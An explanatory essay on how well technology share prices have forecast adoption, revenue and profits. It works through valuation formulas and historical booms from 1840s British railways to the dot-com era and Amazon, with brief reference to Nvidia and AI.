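# How well have technology share prices forecast the spread of new technology?

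## What a share price forecasts and how to check it

A share is a claim on part of a company's future payouts to its owners. If the company sells a new technology, the share's value depends on how many people and firms will use the technology, how soon, and how much profit the company will make from them. Investors have to estimate these things years before anyone knows the answers, as they did for railways in the nineteenth century, electricity in the 1920s, the internet in the late 1990s and artificial intelligence (AI) after 2022. In the first three cases, prices climbed steeply and then fell, while use of the technology kept growing for decades. So even when a share price collapsed, investors may have forecast the technology's spread fairly well but the company's profits poorly.

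Capability means what a technology can do, whether or not anyone uses it. Diffusion means its spread into use by people and firms. Value capture is the share of a technology's benefits that a given company keeps as profit. A company's market value is its share price times the number of shares in issue. Including unexercised options and unissued stock gives a larger figure, sometimes much larger for young firms that pay their staff in options.

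### The present-value formula

Standard theory, as the popular summary of the Nobel Prize (2013) in economics explains it, ties an asset's value to the payments that investors expect from it, with distant payments counting for less than near ones. In symbols:

P = D₁/(1+r) + D₂/(1+r)² + D₃/(1+r)³ + …

Here P is the price today, D₁ is the payout expected one year from now (dividends plus money spent buying back shares), D₂ is the payout expected in two years, and so on. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return that investors require. At a rate of 10%, a payout of $100 due in ten years is worth about $39 today, compared with $46 at 8% and $32 at 12%. Companies with a new technology tend to pay out little at first, so almost all of their value comes from distant payouts, which r affects most.

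Nobody can observe r directly. Damodaran (2025), in *Trillion Dollar Market Caps*, estimated that at the start of November 2025 investors required about 8% a year on large American shares overall, 9–12% on the riskier ones and 6–7% on the safer ones. The rate also moves with interest rates, which depend partly on expected growth.

A share's fundamental value is the present value of the payouts it can reasonably be expected to make, and a bubble is a price above that value. Both definitions rest on averages over everything that might happen. Without any adjustment for risk, a firm with one chance in five of being worth $5 trillion and four chances in five of being worth nothing is worth $1 trillion. Most of the time, its buyers will lose everything without having made a mistake. (Doubt about growth can even raise the average, because a share's value can't fall below zero but has no upper limit.)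 One company's failure is so poor evidence that its price was wrong. The results of a whole sector are better evidence, though not by as much as the number of companies suggests, because technology companies tend to fail together.

### From capability to price

Between what a machine can do and what a share costs there are several steps. The technology has to work, people have to use it, and users or advertisers have to pay for it, which gives the industry its revenue. One firm gets a share of that revenue and keeps part of it as profit. Investors then put a price on the profit. If the firm pays nothing until year n, the last steps multiply together:

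price today = industry revenue in year n × the firm's share × profit margin × price-earnings multiple ÷ (1+r)ⁿ

The multiple is the number of dollars that investors will pay in year n for each dollar of yearly profit.

Damodaran followed this chain for Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. He assumed that yearly sales of AI chips would grow from $80 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2034. He calculated that earning that money back would require $2.5–3 trillion in sales of AI products and services, with about a fifth of that spent on infrastructure. He then assumed that Nvidia's share of the chip market would fall from 80% to 60%, giving it sales of $300 billion a year.

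The terms multiply, so an error in one of them changes the price by the same proportion. An investor who correctly forecast the industry's revenue and the firm's share of it, but expected a 25% margin when the actual margin was 15%, paid two-thirds too much. Errors can also cancel. If the market is twice as large as expected but the firm wins half the expected share of it, the price is the same as if both forecasts had been right. A share can therefore hold its value even if its buyers misjudged the technology.

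Assumptions about how much of a technology's benefit firms will keep deserve particular suspicion. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, estimated that innovators in American business outside farming have kept about 2.2% of the benefit of new technology since the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Most of the benefit passes to consumers. In his example for the late 1990s, "new economy" firms make up 5% of output, and their productivity growth jumps after 1995 from 5% to 15% a year at no cost. That adds about $75 billion of benefit in the initial years. If the firms kept 90% of the benefit, their market value would rise by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. An investor could therefore have been right about productivity but overestimated profit by a factor of about forty. A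 firm with strong patents or locked-in customers can keep far more than the economy-wide average of 2.2%, but it is hard to see how a whole sector could keep forty times as much.

### Working back from a price

Reverse valuation runs the chain the other way, from a share price to the revenue or profit that would justify it. Take a firm worth $1 trillion that will pay its owners nothing for ten years. If they require 10% a year, the firm must be worth $1 trillion × 1.10¹⁰, or $2.59 trillion, at the end. Suppose that its shares then trade at 20 times earnings. It needs a yearly profit of about $130 billion, and at a profit margin of 25% that means about $520 billion of revenue in year ten. Other assumptions give other answers:

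| Return required per year | Revenue needed, 25% margin | Revenue needed, 15% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $430 billion | $720 billion |
| 10% | $520 billion | $865 billion |
| 12% | $620 billion | $1,035 billion |

Issuing new shares raises the value the firm must reach, because today's owners end up with a smaller part of it. If the firm gives its staff enough new shares to increase the total by 2% a year, the $520 billion needed in year ten becomes about $630 billion.

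The table also makes the method look better than it is, because it holds the multiple at 20 in every row, and the multiple is a forecast too. Suppose that in year eleven the firm starts paying out a sum equal to 80% of its year-ten profit, and that payouts then grow by 6% a year. At a required return of 10%, the multiple is 0.8 ÷ (0.10 − 0.06), or 20. At 12%, the same firm would be worth only 13 times earnings and would need about $930 billion of revenue; at 8%, it would be worth 40 times earnings and would need about $215 billion. An "implied revenue" figure in a newspaper is therefore hard to judge without knowing which multiple was used. Even a multiple of 20 assumes that the firm still has years of fast growth ahead after year ten, because 6% a year for ever is faster than the economy as a whole is likely to grow.

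Damodaran avoids the multiple by treating the firm as already mature. His example is Nvidia, valued at $5 trillion, with payouts growing at 4% a year for ever. His slides for the same analysis, NYU Stern's *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues*, put the required return at 9%. Growth provides four percentage points of that return, so payouts in the coming year must provide the other five, or $250 billion. Nvidia earned 64% a year on its owners' capital, so it can grow at 4% by reinvesting about 6% of its profit. Allowing for a year's growth, it needs a profit of about $256 billion now, which at its 53% margin takes revenue of $483 billion.

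The longer a company takes to reach maturity, the more revenue it needs to justify its share price. If Nvidia takes five years and meanwhile pays out 2% of its market value a year, that value has to grow by the other 7% a year, and the revenue needed rises to $678 billion. Profit margins matter even more. A company with the 5% margin of a good discount retailer, earning 10% on its owners' capital, would need $8 trillion or more of revenue to be worth $5 trillion.

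Working out what a share price forecasts doesn't settle whether the price is too high, so Damodaran asks whether each forecast is possible, then plausible, then probable. He calculated that Nvidia's market value of $4.3 trillion in late November 2025 implied about $590 billion of revenue by 2030, or growth of 26% a year. He judged this possible and plausible but improbable.

Adding up the revenue that all rivals' share prices require is a stricter check than testing one company's price. *The Big Market Delusion* (Cornell and Damodaran, 2020) describes how a large new market draws in overconfident founders and financiers, using e-commerce, online advertising and cannabis as cases. Each company's price can look defensible alone even when the prices together require more revenue than the market will ever provide. On the assumptions above, five rivals valued at $1 trillion each need $2.6 trillion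 in revenue together. Each rival's chance of winning doesn't justify the total, because those chances must add up to one and a fair price for each company would already be scaled down by its odds.

### Whether prices can be tested at all

The efficient market hypothesis is the usual reason for treating share prices as forecasts. Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, defines it as the hypothesis that "security prices fully reflect all available information". He adds that this version is surely false, since gathering information and trading on it both cost money. A more sensible version is that prices reflect information up to the point where acting on any more of it would cost as much as it earns. Under either version, an efficient price can still turn out wrong, because it is only the best guess available on the day, and that guess may be poor when the technology is young.

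Testing the efficient-market hypothesis requires a model of what the proper share price would be, and above all of the return that investors require. Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* gives the example of a company that beats its earnings target. Without a pricing model, nobody can say whether its share price should double or triple. Any test of whether prices are right is therefore also a test of the assumed discount rate, and when the test fails, nobody can tell whether the prices or the assumed rate were wrong. Fama calls this the joint-hypothesis problem.

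Suppose, for example, that the trillion-dollar firm's revenue in year ten is $430 billion, and its owners earn 8% a year. If investors required 8%, the price was exactly right. If they required 10%, fundamental value was about $830 billion and they overpaid by a fifth. The same revenue can therefore mean that the price was right or too high, depending on the return investors required.

Economists disagree about whether large swings in share prices are rational. Robert Shiller, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Fama and Lars Peter Hansen, assumed a constant discount rate and concluded that share prices swing far too much for theory to explain. But if the rate varies over time, steady dividends can go with large price swings, according to the Nobel Prize summary. Fama leaned towards the view that variation in expected returns is real and rational, partly because expected returns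 on shares and corporate bonds move together and follow business conditions. But he accepted that existing tests do not establish rationality, and that irrational bubbles "are indistinguishable from rational time-varying expected returns". Campbell (2014), reviewing the laureates' work, notes that Hansen came to see this problem as both an opportunity and an obstacle.

Long booms are the hardest case to check. Shiller and Lawrence Summers considered a share whose fundamental value never changes while its price drifts slowly away and slowly back. Day by day the price looks unpredictable, as an efficient price should. Only returns over several years would reveal the drift, and the data contain few separate periods that long. Fama and Kenneth French found the expected reversals over three to five years in American shares from 1926 to 1985, but the pattern disappeared when they dropped the years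 before 1941.

The best evidence for market efficiency comes from event studies, which track prices in the days around an announcement. The assumed discount rate hardly matters over so short a time, and Fama reads the results as mostly supportive. Event studies show that prices adjust quickly to news, but they cannot show that the starting level was sensible, and a forecast ten or twenty years out depends on that level.

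### Adoption curves

New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve. Few people use them at first, then growth speeds up as each group of users draws in the next, and finally growth slows as fewer potential users remain. The simplest version is the logistic curve, in which the percentage growth rate of use falls linearly as use approaches its maximum.

Investors can learn almost nothing about the ceiling from the early part of the curve. Suppose two products each have 1% of households as users and an initial growth rate of about 50% a year (compounded continuously), but one will level off at 80% of households and the other at 20%. After two years the first has reached 2.7% and the second 2.5%, a difference that most surveys would miss. After ten years they have reached 52% and 18%. A price set in year two therefore depends on a guess about the ceiling, and that guess could be wrong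 by a factor of four without contradicting any figure then available.

An S-curve also explains why prices should move long before use does. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models a technology that temporarily raises the growth of dividends, with the lift rising to a peak as adoption spreads and then fading to zero. The price at any moment includes the whole remaining lift, but each year's lift counts for about 0.97 as much as the year before's, a figure that suits American shares since the Second World War. Suppose the lift is two percentage points in the first year, climbs to ten in the fifth and falls back to two in the ninth. Dividends end up about 65% higher than they would have been. If investors foresee all of this, the price jumps by about 56% at once, before dividends have risen, and then falls relative to dividends. A correct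 forecast can therefore produce a steep early rise in price followed by years in which profits catch up, and that early rise looks like the first half of a bubble.

### Scoring a boom

Share returns alone cannot show how good a forecast was, because any such test also depends on an assumption about the return investors required (the joint-hypothesis problem). Use, revenue and profit can be measured without that assumption. We can therefore check four things about each boom: whether the technology spread (direction), how far (size), how soon (timing) and which firms profited (winners).

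The forecast of direction, that more people will use a technology, is the easiest to get right and the least informative, because it was a safe bet for most technologies that had a stock-market boom. Checking the forecast of size means comparing the revenue implied by the price, which a reverse valuation estimates over a range of discount rates, with the revenue that later came in. Timing needs a separate test because delay lowers a company's value even when the forecast of size is right. If the trillion-dollar firm reaches its $520 billion of revenue in year thirteen instead of year ten, it was worth only about $750 billion at the start, and with a five-year delay about $620 billion. A check on the forecast of winners has to include more than the companies investors could buy at the time, because the profits may go to firms that had not yet listed, or to customers.

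The date on which the price is read matters as much, and choosing the peak requires hindsight. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) searched American data from 1928 on for industries whose shares had more than doubled in two years, both outright and relative to the market. They found 40 cases, of which 21 were followed by a fall of at least 40% within two years. In these, the peak came on average six months after the industry first met these criteria, and prices rose another 30% in between.

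### Why remembered booms are a biased sample

History books seldom mention the other 19 cases. Shares in the American health sector doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by more than 65% a year for the next three years. Average returns after all 40 run-ups roughly matched the market's. But the probability of a crash rose with the size of the run-up, from 20% after a gain of 50% over the market to 53% after a gain of 100% and 80% after a gain of 150%.

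In these studies, whole national markets crashed after booms less often than single industries did, so their record is further from the popular memory of booms that end in crashes. "Bubble" here means only a rise followed by a fall, with no claim about fundamental value. *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015) found 58 calendar years, out of 3,514 in its data, in which a country's market more than doubled after inflation. Four of those markets halved the next year and four doubled again. Over five years, 17% halved and 22% doubled. Industries crashed more often partly because a single industry is less diversified, and partly because Greenwood and colleagues count a 40% fall from any high point along the way, whereas Goetzmann requires the market to halve.

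*Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) counts 65 months in 232 years at which American share prices had at least doubled over the previous three years. Within five years, that gain had fully reversed after ten of those months, and prices had doubled again after seven. These odds are less certain than they look, because the three-year windows overlap and the ten reversals may amount to one or two historical events.

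Hindsight also biases the sample of technologies, which makes investors look better at forecasting than they were. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pástor and Veronesi (2009) point out that researchers study revolutions they already know took place, whereas people who bought the shares did not know whether the technology would catch on. Railways and the internet are on every list because they spread, so their share prices are almost certain to score well for forecasting the direction. Few lists include airships, which Pástor and Veronesi give as an example of a technology that survived only on a small scale.

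## What share prices foretold before the internet

The railway boom of the 1840s, the electricity, radio and car boom of the 1920s, and the computing boom of the early 1970s are old enough to have later figures for use, revenue and profit. Share prices fell by more than half in each case, yet far more people ended up using the technology.

| Technology | Share price at peak | Share price at low | Use near the peak | Use later |
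|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | index of 168 (1845) | 61 (1849) | 2,441 miles of line (1845) | 10,433 miles (1860) |
| American electricity | utilities index of 145 (1929) | 10 (1942) | 68% of homes (1930) | 94% (1950) |
| American radio | RCA, $101 (1929) | $2.50 (1932) | 40% of homes (1930) | 83% (1940) |
| American cars | General Motors, $73 (1929) | $8 (1932) | 23 million cars (1929) | 40 million (1950) |
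| American computing | IBM, $365 (1973) | $150 (1974) | almost no homes (1973) | 51% of homes (2000) |

Investors were right about direction every time, but their forecasts of size, timing and winners were much more uneven.

### British railways in the 1840s

Low interest rates, a growing economy and the companies' fare cuts gave investors good reasons to bid up railway shares in 1843. *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'* (Gareth Campbell, 2010) reports that between 1843 and 1846, third-class traffic on the ten largest railways rose by 187% and passenger receipts by 41%, although the lines grew only 25% longer. Campbell's index of established railways rose from 1,000 in January 1843 to 1,718 in August 1845, while a matching index of other large companies reached only 1,152.

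Promoters then rushed to propose new lines. By November 1845 a list in *The Times* ran to 1,263 projects needing £563 million, slightly more than Britain's output for the year, according to Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). Most of these lines were never built. One enthusiast wanted railways to replace most of the country's main roads "as speedily as may be practicable". Odlyzko takes this to mean 15,000 to 50,000 miles of line, when about 2,000 existed. Great Britain and Ireland had almost 24,000 miles by 1920, so as a forecast it was fairly accurate about size but some seventy years early.

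The forecast of profit was much worse. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) reports that promoters promised a mile of new line would cost about £20,000 to build and bring in £2,000 a year, and that many investors apparently hoped for £3,000. The promoters of three lines in eastern England, later merged as the East Anglian Railway, expected to keep 63% of revenue as profit. At that margin, £2,000 a mile would return about 6% on the cost of construction and £3,000 about 9%, close to the 10% that investors were counting on. Government debt paid about 3%. A new mile actually cost 50–100% more than promised and usually brought in £1,000–1,500 a year. At the midpoints of those ranges, £35,000 and £1,250, the return is little more than 2% even with the same margin.

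Investors could not have predicted this from passenger numbers. Samuel Smiles, a railway secretary who later wrote *Self-Help*, compared 13 established railways with the estimates their promoters had given Parliament. In 1846 they carried 230% of the expected passengers and 250% of the expected goods. But Odlyzko found that their revenue was almost exactly on target and their profits were far below it, partly because many of the extra passengers were making short trips between local stations. Many investors judged the boom by use and concluded that the forecasts had been too cautious.

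The industry's revenue grew from £6.1 million in 1845 to £12.7 million in 1850 and £26.4 million in 1860, but at first invested capital grew faster. Revenue fell from 6.9% of invested capital in 1845 to 4.8% in 1848, and didn't return to the 1845 level until 1855. So investors had the timing wrong by about a decade, a long wait for shareholders who still owed the company instalments on their shares.

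Even the safest railway shares, those in established lines, did badly. With dividends included, £1,000 invested in them at the start of 1843 had become £1,056 by the end of 1850, against £1,513 for the other large companies in Campbell's sample. The novelist Charlotte Brontë held shares in the York and North Midland Railway that fell from £120 to £20. Customers gained most. Railways carried 25 million passengers in 1842, 73 million in 1850 and more than 1.1 billion in 1900, according to UMass Dartmouth's *Construction of the rail network in Britain, 1830-1900* (2018).

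Campbell thinks railway share prices were reasonable given what happened to dividends in the short run. For each of 417 weeks, he compared railways with 20 large companies in other industries, allowing for dividends, size and risk. Based on current dividends alone, railways looked too expensive in 31 or 110 weeks, depending on the form of the equation. When he also accounted for changes in dividends over the next two years, the overpricing disappeared. Dividends on established railways rose from 4.3% of paid-in capital in 1843 to 7.2% in July 1847, almost two years after share prices peaked, then fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850.

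This test gives investors a lot of credit because it assumes they expected the dividends that companies later paid. It also leaves out the newly promoted companies, which had no dividends yet. When Campbell extended the horizon to five years, between 9 and 17 weeks of overpricing reappeared, which suggests that investors anticipated dividends about two years ahead.

Odlyzko takes the harsher view that the market was plainly inefficient, since anyone could have compared the promises of the 1830s with the results of the 1840s. In both accounts, however, investors priced the existing lines sensibly for the near future but failed to work out what tripling the network would do to profits. Inexperience doesn't explain the failure. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner found very few naive investors in the records, and railway insiders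 did no better than other experienced people. Campbell and Turner's *'The Greatest Bubble in History'* (2010) finds that rising risk from mass adoption, Pástor and Veronesi's explanation of such booms, doesn't account for the prices either.

An earlier railway boom may have misled investors in the 1840s. Shares soared in the mid-1830s and then collapsed, but the resulting lines became profitable, and within a few years people regarded the collapse as premature. Odlyzko argues that these investors drew the wrong lesson from this. The 1830s boom would have looked like a failure in 1838 but a success in 1844.

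### Electricity, radio and cars in the 1920s

American investors in the 1920s had several new technologies to buy at once. Frederick Lewis Allen's popular history *Only Yesterday* (1931) lists prices for March 1928 and September 1929, adjusted for share splits. General Electric went from $129 to $396 and General Motors from $140 to $182. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which made radios and owned many of the key patents, went from $94.50 to $505. (The $101 in the table above is the same price after a five-for-one split.)

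RCA paid no dividend on its ordinary shares and sold for about 32 times its 1928 earnings. To give investors a 10% annual return, it had to quadruple its profit by 1939, assuming, as for the trillion-dollar firm earlier, that its shares would sell for 20 times earnings after ten years. Instead, its profit fell from about $20 million in 1928 to about $8 million in 1939, while the share of homes with a radio roughly doubled. Investors were right that Americans would buy radios, and they had picked the leading company. But competition and the Depression pushed the average price of a set from well over $100 to under $50 within a few years, and an antitrust settlement in 1932 separated RCA from General Electric and Westinghouse.

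General Motors shows that investors could tell companies apart. At the peak its shares cost about 13 times earnings, far less than RCA's, and by 1936 its profit had nearly returned to the 1929 level. The forecast for cars went wrong on timing. American factories sold about 4.5 million cars in 1929 and 1.1 million in 1932, and they did not pass the 1929 figure until 1949. No investor in 1929 could have predicted this from an adoption curve, because a depression and then a war caused it.

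Electricity was the steadiest business of the three, and its shares did worst over the long run. American homes used more electricity in 1932 than in 1929. But many investors owned the utilities through holding companies, which borrowed heavily to buy other companies that had also borrowed. Middle West Utilities, one of the largest, went into receivership in 1932. The Dow Jones utilities index did not return to its 1929 peak until the 1960s, years after electricity had reached practically every American home.

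Economists still argue about whether share prices were too high in 1929. Rappoport and White (1993) found that the interest premium on loans secured by shares jumped in 1928 and 1929, as if lenders expected a crash. McGrattan and Prescott (2004) estimated the value of companies' capital, including intangible capital such as know-how, and concluded that shares were cheap even at the peak. These answers differ mostly because of assumptions about capital that does not appear on balance sheets.

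Nicholas (2008), in *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?*, got around some of this by comparing companies with one another. He matched American companies' market values from 1910 to 1939 to their patents, and used citations in much later patents to judge which inventions mattered. Investors paid significantly more for a company's patents in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and more for the better ones. In the crash, they did not mark down patents more than factories and machinery. This is good evidence that investors in the 1920s could recognise important technology, but weaker evidence that share prices overall were right, because a market that values every company at twice its worth can still rank them correctly. The same limit applies to Campbell's railway test.

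### Computing from the early 1970s

At the end of 1972, IBM's market value (issued shares only) was about $47 billion, or 37 times its yearly profit. The company dominated the market for large business computers. Its shares then fell by almost 60% in less than two years, in a crash that nearly halved the American stock market.

IBM's revenue rose from $9.5 billion in 1972 to $34 billion in 1982, and its profit rose from $1.3 billion to $4.4 billion, or about 13% a year. Yet to earn 10% a year, including dividends, investors who bought at the end of 1972 needed IBM to be worth about $100 billion ten years later, or 23 times its 1982 profit. It was worth about $58 billion, or 13 times. Inflation accounts for much of the gap. Consumer prices more than doubled over the decade, so profit grew by only about half in real terms, and investors facing high inflation and interest rates demanded a higher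 return. Investors in 1972 were close on the future size of IBM's business in dollars, but they used too low a discount rate.

Share prices were less good at forecasting which companies would profit. Siegel (1998) studied the "Nifty Fifty", a group of large growth companies popular with institutions in 1972. Their shares then sold for 42 times earnings on average, against 19 for the S&P 500 index. From 1972 to 1998 the group returned almost as much as the index, but its technology companies, such as IBM, Xerox and Digital Equipment, lagged behind sellers of consumer brands. About a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, and 51% of homes had one in 2000. Much of the profit from the spread of computers went to Microsoft and Apple, which did not exist in 1972, and to Intel, which had only just listed its shares.

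Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, suggest that the crash of 1973–74 was a forecast of the spread of information technology. In their account, investors learned of a technology that established companies would be slow to adopt and that new companies would eventually use to displace them. The established companies lost value at once. The new ones did not yet have shares to buy, so the whole market fell, and it recovered only when they listed. Consistent with this, American shares stayed low relative to output from the mid-1970s to the early 1980s, the companies already listed in 1972 did not lead the later recovery, and the industries that went on to invest most in information technology had the biggest falls in the crash.

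This argument implies that a new technology can push share prices down before it spreads. But 1973 was also the year of the oil shock. Hobijn and Jovanovic answer that if oil were the cause, shares in energy-intensive industries should have fallen most, and they did not. Inflation is harder to rule out. Modigliani and Cohn (1979) argued that investors wrongly discounted real profits at nominal interest rates and so undervalued shares by about half. With only one crash and several possible causes at once, the data can't show how much of the fall was due to news about computers. It also seems unlikely that investors in 1973 foresaw which industries would need computers in the 1990s, when they did not foresee personal computers.

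### How often an innovation brings a boom and a fall

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) examined 51 major innovations that came to market between 1825 and 2000. It found that in 73% of cases, the shares of the companies behind the innovation then went through a bubble, meaning a rapid rise followed by a decline.

Most earlier work had identified bubbles by looking back at price charts, but Sorescu and colleagues used formal statistical tests. An earlier version of their study (2014), which covered 16 innovations, tracked both the share prices and the dividends of the companies involved. Comparing the two separates price rises that were justified by dividends from those that were not. The joint-hypothesis problem still applies to these tests.

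Bubbles were larger for more radical innovations, meaning those least like existing products, and for those the public had heard most about when they came to market. They were also larger for innovations with indirect network effects, which gain value as other companies build products around them, as the smartphone did with apps. All three traits, which the internet and AI share, make future use both potentially huge and hard to estimate, so a bubble could come from an honest mistake as well as from a craze.

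Surprisingly, the companies' shares beat the market from the start of the bubble to its end. INFORMS's summary, *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), takes this to mean that the innovations added value despite the bubbles. The companies also sold new shares during the bubble, in amounts proportional to its size, and the money raised was associated with faster growth in awareness of the innovation, even after prices fell. Selling shares at a high price helps the existing owners at the expense of the buyers, so the company can gain while many of its shareholders lose. Anyone who bought near the peak did far worse than the average for the whole episode. Morck, an economist at the University of Alberta, suggested in 2021 that such manias may even benefit the economy, because companies otherwise spend too little on new technology.

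The 73% is of limited use for judging a current boom because the sample contains only innovations that turned out to be major. British railways don't fit the more favorable half of the result, since owners of established lines ended 1850 about 30% behind owners of other large companies. The 73% also isn't comparable with the crash rate that Greenwood and colleagues found, because they studied steep price rises rather than innovations.

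### Whether share prices run ahead of productivity

If share prices contain real news about technology, they should move before productivity does. Beaudry and Portier (2006), in *Stock Prices, News, and Economic Fluctuations*, tested this on American data from 1948 to 2000. They used the usual stand-in for technology, total factor productivity, which is output after subtracting the contribution of labour and capital. They isolated the movements in share prices that were unrelated to productivity at the time, and separately the surprises that drive productivity in the long run. The two series were almost the same. After such a surprise, share prices jumped at once and productivity followed a few years later, while consumption, investment and hours worked rose in between. Beaudry and Portier attributed about half of business cycle fluctuations to these surprises.

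Later economists challenged that claim. Kurmann and Mertens (2014) showed that in the versions with more than two variables, the method cannot single out one "news" shock from the many that are consistent with the data. Barsky and Sims (2011) defined news as the shock that best predicts future productivity while leaving current productivity unchanged. In their estimates, good news raised consumption but at first reduced hours, investment and output, which is hard to reconcile with technology news driving booms. These criticisms mostly concern the business cycle. The narrower finding that share prices tend to rise before productivity does has held up better, and it is the one that matters for reading share prices as forecasts.

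Even so, it is an average for a whole economy over half a century. The sample includes very few technological revolutions, and a market that is right about productivity on average can be badly wrong about one of them. Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep little of the benefit is another reason for caution.

Patents give a much larger sample. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, estimated what American patents issued from 1926 to 2010 were worth to the companies that received them. They used the change in a company's share price in the few days after each patent was granted, after removing ordinary market noise. Patents with higher estimated values later received more citations. A company whose innovation by this measure was one standard deviation higher grew by an extra 2.5–4.6% over the next five years, while a company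 whose competitors' innovation was higher by the same amount lost 2.7–5.1%. Investors therefore do recognise valuable inventions, often before other inventors have had time to build on them.

These effects are real but small compared with the price rises in a boom. A share price's response to one patent is tiny next to its daily fluctuations, and can be detected only by averaging over very many patents. An investor looking at one technology can't average in this way. If a sector's shares have doubled, knowing that share prices predict a few percentage points of extra growth on average hardly helps the investor judge whether the doubling was justified.

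Predictions from share prices also get worse in booms, when people most want to use them. *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, 2022) used more than a million patents to compare the value implied by share prices with what later happened to the companies. It tracked results for up to five years in 49 industries, according to the Carlson School of Management's *Market bubbles blur the value of innovation* (2022). During bubbles, a new patent raised its owner's share price by 40% more than later results justified. A reader who knew that a bubble was under way could scale the market's reaction down by somewhat under a third. That would correct only the jump after a patent, not any drift that had already occurred in the rest of the share price.

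Competitors' shares are more revealing. In a bubble they hardly moved when a rival won a patent, even though the rival's invention later hurt the competitors' profits. Investors raised the prices of likely winners without lowering those of the losers. This is the adding-up error that Cornell and Damodaran describe, measured here across a million patents. The most useful check these studies offer on a single boom is whether shares have fallen in the companies that the new technology should damage. If they haven't, the winners' prices probably include profits that investors in other companies also expect to keep.

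## What internet shares implied in 2000 and what followed

Forecasts from the dot-com boom in young internet companies are easier to check than those from the booms in railways, radio or computing. The US Census Bureau began counting online retail sales in the last quarter of 1999, about five months before share prices peaked, and has published the figure every quarter since. Research firms gave dates and amounts in their forecasts of online trade, so several can be compared with an official count.

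### The growth that investors paid for

Ofek and Richardson (2002), in *The Valuation and Market Rationality of Internet Stock Prices*, worked out what investors had to believe in February 2000 to justify the share prices of 400 companies that did only internet business. Excluding unexercised options, these companies made up about 6% of the market value of all American public companies.

As a group the companies lost money, so they had no price-earnings multiple from which to work out what investors expected. Ofek and Richardson gave them a hypothetical profit, equal to their actual revenue times the profit margin of established companies in the same industry. The 50 online retailers, for example, had revenue of $4.5 billion and a net loss of $3.6 billion. They would have earned $85 million at the 1.9% margin of ordinary retailers. Investors valued them at $72.7 billion, or 856 times that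 hypothetical profit. The multiple for the whole sector was 605.

Even a multiple of 605 is reasonable if profit grows fast enough for long enough. Suppose that the companies reinvest all their profit for T years and then trade at an ordinary multiple. Then:

multiple today = later multiple × ((1 + g) ÷ (1 + r))ᵀ

Here g is the yearly growth of profit and r is the discount rate. If the later multiple is 20 and investors want no return, profit has to grow by a factor of 605 ÷ 20, or about 30. Over ten years, that is 40.6% a year. If investors want a 16% annual return, profit has to grow by 63.1% a year. With the same return, a period of thirty years and a later multiple of 30, it still has to grow by 28.2% a year.

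Very few companies have grown that fast. *Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) found that companies sustain high growth no more often than chance would predict. In its data for 1951–1998, which Ofek and Richardson used for comparison, only 2% of companies raised their profit by more than 31.3% a year over ten years. Among the largest companies, only 2% exceeded 22.6%. To justify their prices in 2000, internet companies as a whole had to grow faster than nearly all individual companies had in the previous half-century.

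At a 10% return, a multiple of 20 and the same 1.9% margin, the 50 online retailers needed about $495 billion of revenue in 2010. All American retailers together sold $167 billion online that year, according to FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales*, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's copy of the Census series. Their online sales did not reach $495 billion until 2018. The comparison is a little unfair, because some online businesses sell abroad, and a marketplace such as eBay, which charges sellers a fee, has a much higher margin than a shop. But even at a 5% margin, the 50 companies needed about $190 billion, still more than all American retailers sold online in 2010.

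If internet companies looked expensive only because they had listed their shares so young, the youngest should have had by far the highest multiples, but Ofek and Richardson found that age explained less than 1% of the differences between companies. They answered the argument that these companies had valuable options to enter new businesses by saying that any such option must eventually produce revenue. A better defence of the prices is that Ofek and Richardson's calculation treats growth as known. Uncertainty about growth raises a share's value, so investors could have expected somewhat less growth on average and still paid these prices.

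### Amazon's price, scenario by scenario

Amazon had $1.6 billion of revenue in 1999 and an operating loss of almost $600 million. In *Valuing dot-coms*, five McKinsey consultants (Desmet, Francis and colleagues, 2000) showed that its share price could still make sense. They set out four scenarios for Amazon in 2010, discounted the cash flows in each back to 1999, and weighted the results by probability.

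| | Sales in 2010 | Operating margin | Value in 1999 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | $85 billion | 14% | $79 billion | 5% |
| Scenario B | $60 billion | 11% | $37 billion | 35% |
| Scenario C | $41 billion | 8% | $15 billion | 35% |
| Scenario D | $17 billion | 7% | $3 billion | 25% |
| What happened | $34 billion | 4% | | |

Amazon's probability-weighted value was $23 billion, equal to its market value at the end of October 1999. More pessimistic probabilities lowered the estimate to $16 billion, and more optimistic ones raised it to $32 billion. According to Damodaran (2014), in *If you build it (revenues), they (profits) will come*, Amazon's market value later reached $35 billion, more than even the optimistic probabilities supported.

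Amazon's sales in 2010 fell between the two lowest of the consultants' four scenarios, and its margin was below all four. Scenario B assumed 120 million customers spending $500 each. Amazon had about 130 million customers in 2010, but they spent only about $260 each. The scenario was therefore close on the number of users but assumed about twice the actual spending per user.

Damodaran published his own valuation of Amazon in January 2000 and later checked it. His revenue forecasts were too high in every year through 2010 and too low afterwards, and his profit forecasts were too high. In 2014 he valued the shares at $175 when they traded at $295, assuming Amazon would have about $250 billion of revenue in 2024 at a 7.4% margin. Its actual revenue that year was $638 billion, at a margin of almost 11%. More than half of the operating profit came from renting out computing power, a business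 that none of McKinsey's scenarios included.

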